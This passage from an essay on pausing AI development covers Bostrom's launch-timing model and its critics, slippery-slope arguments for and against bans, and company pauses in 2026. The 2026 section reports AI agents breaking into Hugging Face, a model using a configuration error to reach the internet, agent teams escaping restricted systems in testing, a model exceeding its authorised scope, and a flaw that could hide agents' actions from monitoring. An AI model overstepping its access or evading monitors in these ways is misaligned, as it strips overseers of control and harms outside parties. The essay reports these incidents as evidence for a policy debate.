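As in the example about differential research, the value of delay comes from the work people do during it, so slowing safety research does much of the same damage as stopping it. Suppose a ban with a few exemptions reduced *k* from 10 percent to 1 percent. People who cared only about their own survival would then launch at once, since under the rule they would accept any risk below 71 percent. Humanity would do best to wait about 170 years and launch at a risk of 9 percent. Its chance of surviving to a successful launch would be 77 percent, compared with 95 percent when safety research runs at full speed.

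### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of arguing in a way that lets him avoid responsibility. Bostrom states that he considers only existing people, which Haggstrom calls a "deniability clause". Readers may come away believing that humanity should hurry, but if someone calls this reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Haggstrom holds him responsible for publishing this analysis now and postponing the impersonal one to a future that may never come. He also fears that politicians and AI executives will take the paper as a guide.

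Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he said in the LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one group in a "moral parliament", whose demands are worth knowing even if other groups outvote it. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like advice, and in the abstract he compares superintelligence to surgery before he mentions whose interests the comparison leaves out. Haggstrom's worry about how people will use the paper is fair even if Bostrom has been open about its limits.

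Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and neglects what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to gamble with their lives on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. The comparison with surgery strengthens his demand for consent, because a launch would put everybody at risk, including those who had refused.

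Several critics on LessWrong made the related point that people want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, as well as to live longer themselves. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. That answers the point about relatives, but not the one about humanity continuing. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to all possible future people. One critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

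Bostrom's launch dates hold only for people who have almost no concern for future generations. One reader proposed that people might give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The best launch for people now alive comes after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 percent, and gives them about 910 expected years each. If they accept about 820 years instead, they can wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent, which cuts the chance of extinction by two-thirds.

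Another critic compared two offers. Under the first, superintelligence has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years. Under the second, it is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Both offers have the same value in the simplest model, yet nearly everyone would find the second monstrous, and the first seems worse because it will probably leave no future generations. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance. The first answer is sound, and it also means it would be a mistake to quote the 97 percent figure as a tolerable level of risk.

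Critics also said that Bostrom had left out other ways to save lives, such as anti-ageing medicine and cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, but he agreed that success in either would justify a longer wait. His paper calculates that if developers could launch today at a 50 percent risk, and ordinary deaths fell to the rate he expects after superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, and his main tables in effect assume it won't happen. Since a lower death rate would justify a longer pause, supporters of delay have a good reason to fund medical research, and there is a reason to exempt narrow medical AI from any ban.

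Some readers pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, because a few powerful people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The models leave out lives worse than death. Including them would favour a later launch if waiting made such outcomes less likely.

Repeating the calculation every year would not postpone the launch forever, as one reader worried it would. The risk at which people should launch depends on *m* and *k*, while the actual risk keeps falling. If the best wait is nine years today, it will be eight in a year's time, unless one of the rates changes.

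### How a pause can do harm

Even if a delay of the right length would help, governments might impose one of a different length. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some, including secret work, cheating and overhang, also appear in the case against bans. Others concern credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them.

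A pause could also change who controls AI. An exemption for national security would move work from companies to the armed forces, which are less open and more interested in destructive uses. It could also help a small group use AI to seize power. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require an apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A recession could make people see politics as a fight over a fixed supply of wealth. Campaigning for a pause might radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against their critics and push out their safety researchers.

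Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, and a list of possible harms can't show that a pause would be harmful overall. One could write an equally long list of possible harms from a race. The list is more useful for comparing kinds of pause. Bostrom acknowledges that campaigns for a pause might do good even if they fail, for example by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a compromise.

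He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that leads last only a few months, which is a weakness of this option. But in his scenario the first three and a half months after the capability arrives are the most productive, so even a short lead could be valuable if the developer saved it for then.

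A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but it brings more of the harms on the list, especially military control. An international prohibition with good inspections might avoid some of those harms, since no country would have an exempt programme. But because the work couldn't continue anywhere, this kind of ban is also the most likely to become permanent by accident. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a close race. Under it, the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

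## Slippery slopes in both directions

Bostrom's limited agreement would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, but some critics expect such a pause to grow into a permanent ban, and the ban into a police state. Some people who fear AI have the opposite worry, that an exception for careful developers will grow into an all-out race. Some slippery-slope arguments are sound, although logic textbooks often list them as a fallacy.

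### What makes a slope slippery

A sound slippery-slope argument has a first step, a mechanism that makes each later step more likely, and no dependable stopping point. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) gives the example of a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin even once. She could stop at first, but pleasure would lead her to repeat the dose, and withdrawal would later make it hard to refuse. She would lose control somewhere in a "gray zone", and she can't tell beforehand where. This loss of control distinguishes the argument from an ordinary warning about bad consequences.

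A slippery slope argument does not have to prove that the worst outcome will happen. Walton (1992) holds that it can reasonably shift the burden of proof, so that people who want the first step have to explain what would prevent that outcome.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh uses a looser definition. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), a slope exists whenever a decision that someone might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that he opposes. Showing that a pause differs from a ban therefore does not rule out a slope, because future voters, judges and legislators may not respect the difference. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes how a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied in 1993 that restricting cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later banned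 smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns.

A chain of events can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Suppose licences for AI developers could lead to a pause, the pause to a permanent ban, the ban to control of ideas, and that control to a surveillance state. If each step has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of a surveillance state is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If each step has a 50 percent chance, it is about 6 percent. Only the risk that licences add counts against them. If a surveillance state had a 30 percent chance of arising without licences and a 41 percent chance with them, licences would add 11 percentage points. But if licences could lead to a surveillance state in several ways, the total risk would be higher than the risk from any one of them.

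*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Rizzo and Whitman, likewise requires only that each step make the next more likely, not inevitable. *Living on a Slippery Slope* is more sceptical, and objects that people use these arguments mainly to defend the status quo by making others fear change. In AI the status quo is rapid development, so this objection applies more to opponents of a pause than to people who warn of a race, though it is a reason to examine the opponents' argument closely, not to reject it.

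### How a moderate law can become a strict one

Volokh shows how voters can slide towards an outcome without changing their minds. In his invented example, marijuana is legal, and changing the law takes 55 percent of the vote.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight from legal marijuana to a strictly enforced ban | 50% | Fails |
| Go from legal marijuana to a lightly enforced ban | 60% | Passes |
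| Go from light to strict enforcement | 60% | Passes |
| Go from the strict ban back to legal marijuana | 50% | Fails |

The swing voters are the 20 percent who would prefer to keep marijuana legal but think flouting a law is worse than enforcing it harshly. They vote against the ban but, once it exists, vote for strict enforcement. Another 20 percent wanted a lightly enforced ban, and by voting for it they helped bring about strict enforcement, the result they like least.

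A limit on AI training could lead to stricter rules in this way. Voters who see little need for the limit may still object to smugglers ignoring it while honest companies obey it. Yudkowsky and Soares already argue for the next step, a ban on research.

A moderate law can also make a stricter one easier to enforce. In Volokh's example, police could use a gun register to find out whose houses to search if the government later decided to confiscate guns. A register of AI chips would similarly make it easier to shut them all down. But a government that wanted to control ideas would still have to build a separate and more intrusive system, so the slope towards prohibition most naturally stops between controlling chips and controlling ideas.

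### From a pause to a police state

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause on two grounds in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought governments would probably never establish a global pause that achieved what its advocates wanted. If they did, she expected that enforcing it would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

She also distinguished an ideal pause from the one real governments would adopt. In the realistic version, companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and cheaper hardware would make enforcement harder every year. Safety researchers would need official approval for their work. When to lift the pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Countries inside the pause might be tempted to attack countries outside it.

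Some of these predictions imply a weak pause full of loopholes rather than tyranny. Belrose argues that a pause would either leak or require oppressive enforcement. That leaves out a pause that leaks a little, costs a moderate amount and works for a few years. One critic suggested using a national pause as a stopgap while countries negotiated something stronger. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't ensure an agreement will follow, and that she opposed a global pause anyway.

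In 2023 Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than a decade with no fixed end. Governments might ban it outright, extend a temporary pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody could comply. He expected a temporary pause to be extended by default. If the law required proof that a system was not hiding its intentions, developers might be unable to provide it for decades. He also argued that the overhang would grow the longer a pause lasted, making officials more afraid to end it.

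Barnett argued that falling training costs could turn a long pause into a police state. He estimated in 2023 that training with 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the later MIRI draft, cost about a million dollars. As the price fell, governments would have to watch more and more people. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a worldwide police state could sustain a ban for more than a few decades. He accepted that even this would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but found the evidence for one too weak.

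Some past moratoriums ended, while others lasted or expanded. Biologists ended their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA, and after three years the United States lifted a 2014 pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut several reactors for a planned three months, then abandoned nuclear power altogether. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. The accident revived that plan, so the case is weaker evidence of a slippery slope than it looks.

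Safety rules in the United States made new nuclear reactors too expensive to build, and this is the usual example of a ban that nobody voted for. It supports Barnett's prediction that regulation can become a ban in practice. But it counts against his prediction about a police state, because the country stopped building reactors for decades without becoming one, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

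Barnett could reply that nobody can build a reactor in secret, whereas falling costs might eventually let someone build advanced AI in secret with a few chips. But restrictions would slow the fall in costs by driving money and talented people into other fields. A police state might not sustain a ban any better than ordinary regulation would. Under either, the ban would last only if each new generation of officials thought it was worth keeping. The precedents cover about 50 years, so they suggest that a ban could last for decades without tyranny, but they are little evidence of whether it could last for centuries.

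Some supporters of restraint hope that a small step will lead to larger ones. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay whose author declared ties to Anthropic, considers a ban on building larger models that starts with weak enforcement at home and no sign of progress abroad. The author was hopeful, though with very low confidence, that the signal sent by the ban would lead to progress on both. Volokh argues that it can be rational to be suspicious of a modest proposal when its backers also want a broader one. But this suspicion may also lead people to reject a good policy for fear of what follows it.

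Scott Alexander is a moderate who faces this choice. In *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten review of the 2023 debate, he gave AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world. He also saw more than a 50 percent chance that, without AI, humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century. He therefore dreaded a permanent ban, but thought short, carefully designed pauses could help a great deal. Whether he should support a pause depends on how likely it is to stay short.

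### The pauses of 2026

The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 mostly stayed short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. That month OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this pause to the break-in and to signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.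 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it paused all training of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. It also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters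 reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's pauses became broader, from one that stopped access to a single model in July to one that stopped most work on its best models in September. But they didn't get longer, and a new incident or test result prompted each one. So they show little sign of a slide towards prohibition.

Short pauses by companies are weak evidence of how long a legal ban would last. A company loses money while it pauses and can resume whenever it chooses. A legislature has to assemble a majority to repeal a ban, and an official who lifts one may be blamed for the next accident while getting little credit for the benefits. A government ban could therefore last much longer than a company's voluntary pause.

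The September pause also shows how easily voluntary restraint can end. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Three weeks after training restarted, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

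### From a safety laboratory to a race

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without having to make money for investors. Some of its founders feared that Google would otherwise dominate the field. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. The next year it created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars.

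In 2021 former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety. They had a version of their chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude four months later. The two companies are now close rivals. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

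Safety-minded developers argue that they must be at the frontier to make AI safe, because they need advanced systems to study and because governments and other companies are more likely to listen to a leader. But advanced systems are expensive, so the laboratory needs investors, the investors expect products, and the products have to match those of competitors. Each step makes the next harder to refuse. Nobody can say how close to the frontier is close enough, so even a laboratory that could do useful safety research from a year behind can always find a reason to catch up.

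Anthropic tried to create a stopping point in September 2023, when it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

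Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. One argument for the exception for close races is that a developer that stops alone barely delays the danger and loses influence over how it arrives. Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when the developer has a lot to lose by stopping.

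That title was premature, since both companies paused some of their work a few months later. But those pauses lasted only weeks, and the revision matters most for a long pause that lets rivals catch up. If Anthropic is right that such a pause by a single company does little good, its original promise was never a dependable stopping point. Amodei's call in September for companies to coordinate their pace is consistent with this, because no company would have to hold back alone.

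The safety-minded laboratories did make the exceptions and end up racing, but this history doesn't prove that they caused the race. Google and Meta were already investing heavily, and Chinese companies had their own reasons to compete. If the chance of a race was 80 percent without these laboratories and 95 percent with them, they raised it by 15 percentage points, and their safety research might justify that increase.

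### Which slope is steeper

The pressure to accelerate AI research is currently stronger than the pressure to ban it, because companies can take steps towards a race on their own. Those steps often bring in money that makes the next one easier, and a competitor's decision can force a company to take them. Each step towards prohibition needs legislators, officials or voters to act, usually in public and against companies with money to spend on lobbying. However, a frightening accident could quickly strengthen the pressure for a ban.

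The evidence is also better for the slope towards acceleration. People who fear that a ban would lead to a police state have to argue from other technologies, such as reactors and cloning, while some AI safety laboratories have already become companies racing to build AI, within about ten years. The final step on a slope becomes more likely as the earlier ones happen. If there are four steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of reaching the last is 41 percent at the start and 80 percent after the first three.

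A brief pause in AI research is easier to reverse than a brief acceleration. A government can lift a pause after six months and recover most of what it gave up, although AI might have saved some of the people who died in the meantime. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, or an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. The difference is smaller for the worst outcomes of each path. Extinction is permanent, and a surveillance state might be too, especially if its rulers kept advanced AI for themselves. A research ban also becomes harder to reverse as experts leave the field, so a permanent ban may be no easier to undo than a race that ends short of catastrophe.

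### Devices that stop a slide

One unlikely step is enough to make the whole slide unlikely. If a slide has four steps, each 80 percent likely, the chance of reaching the end is 41 percent. A safeguard that lowers one step to 20 percent reduces that chance to 10 percent.

An expiry date can end a ban that voters are too divided to repeal. In Volokh's example, the strict ban survives because only half of voters want to repeal it. If it expired unless 55 percent voted to renew it, it would lapse, since only half prefer it to no ban. The light ban would be renewed with 60 percent of the vote. But legislators can renew laws by habit. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date also lets developers prepare to race as soon as the ban ends.

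Stated conditions for resuming tie the end of a pause to safety instead of a set date. Developers must be able to meet those conditions. Requiring proof that a system is safe could turn a pause into a permanent ban, as Barnett feared, while requiring only that a company feel confident could let it resume too soon. A better condition would be that independent testers fail to break a system's containment over a fixed period. Someone other than the developer also has to control the conditions, or the developer can rewrite them when they become expensive to meet, as Anthropic did.

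Outside audits help prevent both slippery slopes, because the same test can justify stopping or resuming. METR and Redwood found problems that OpenAI needed to fix, and their approval of the fixes could have given the public a better reason to accept the restart. Audits would help most if the law required the auditors' approval before a restart.

A law that covers only training above a set amount of computation leaves most research alone, but companies will look for loopholes, and each one creates pressure for a broader law. Volokh suggests that firm constitutional rights can make people more willing to accept small restrictions, because courts would block larger ones. For example, guaranteeing researchers the right to publish and discuss AI could win support for a training limit from people who fear control of ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to reject that guarantee, because it would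 protect research they want to ban.

Protecting safety research keeps a pause from becoming a Butlerian ban and helps developers meet the conditions for ending the pause. But the slide towards a race began with an exception for safety, and some safety work also improves capabilities. Governments could limit the exception to research on existing models, or to a few supervised laboratories that sell no products. Researchers who needed a more advanced system would then have to justify building it to someone who wouldn't profit from it.

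Supporters of opposing policies could also trade concessions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* recommends pairing proposals so that one victory doesn't help a side win the next. A legislature might pass a training limit together with faster approval for medical AI, and set both to expire on the same day. Each side would then risk losing its own gains if it refused to renew the other's.
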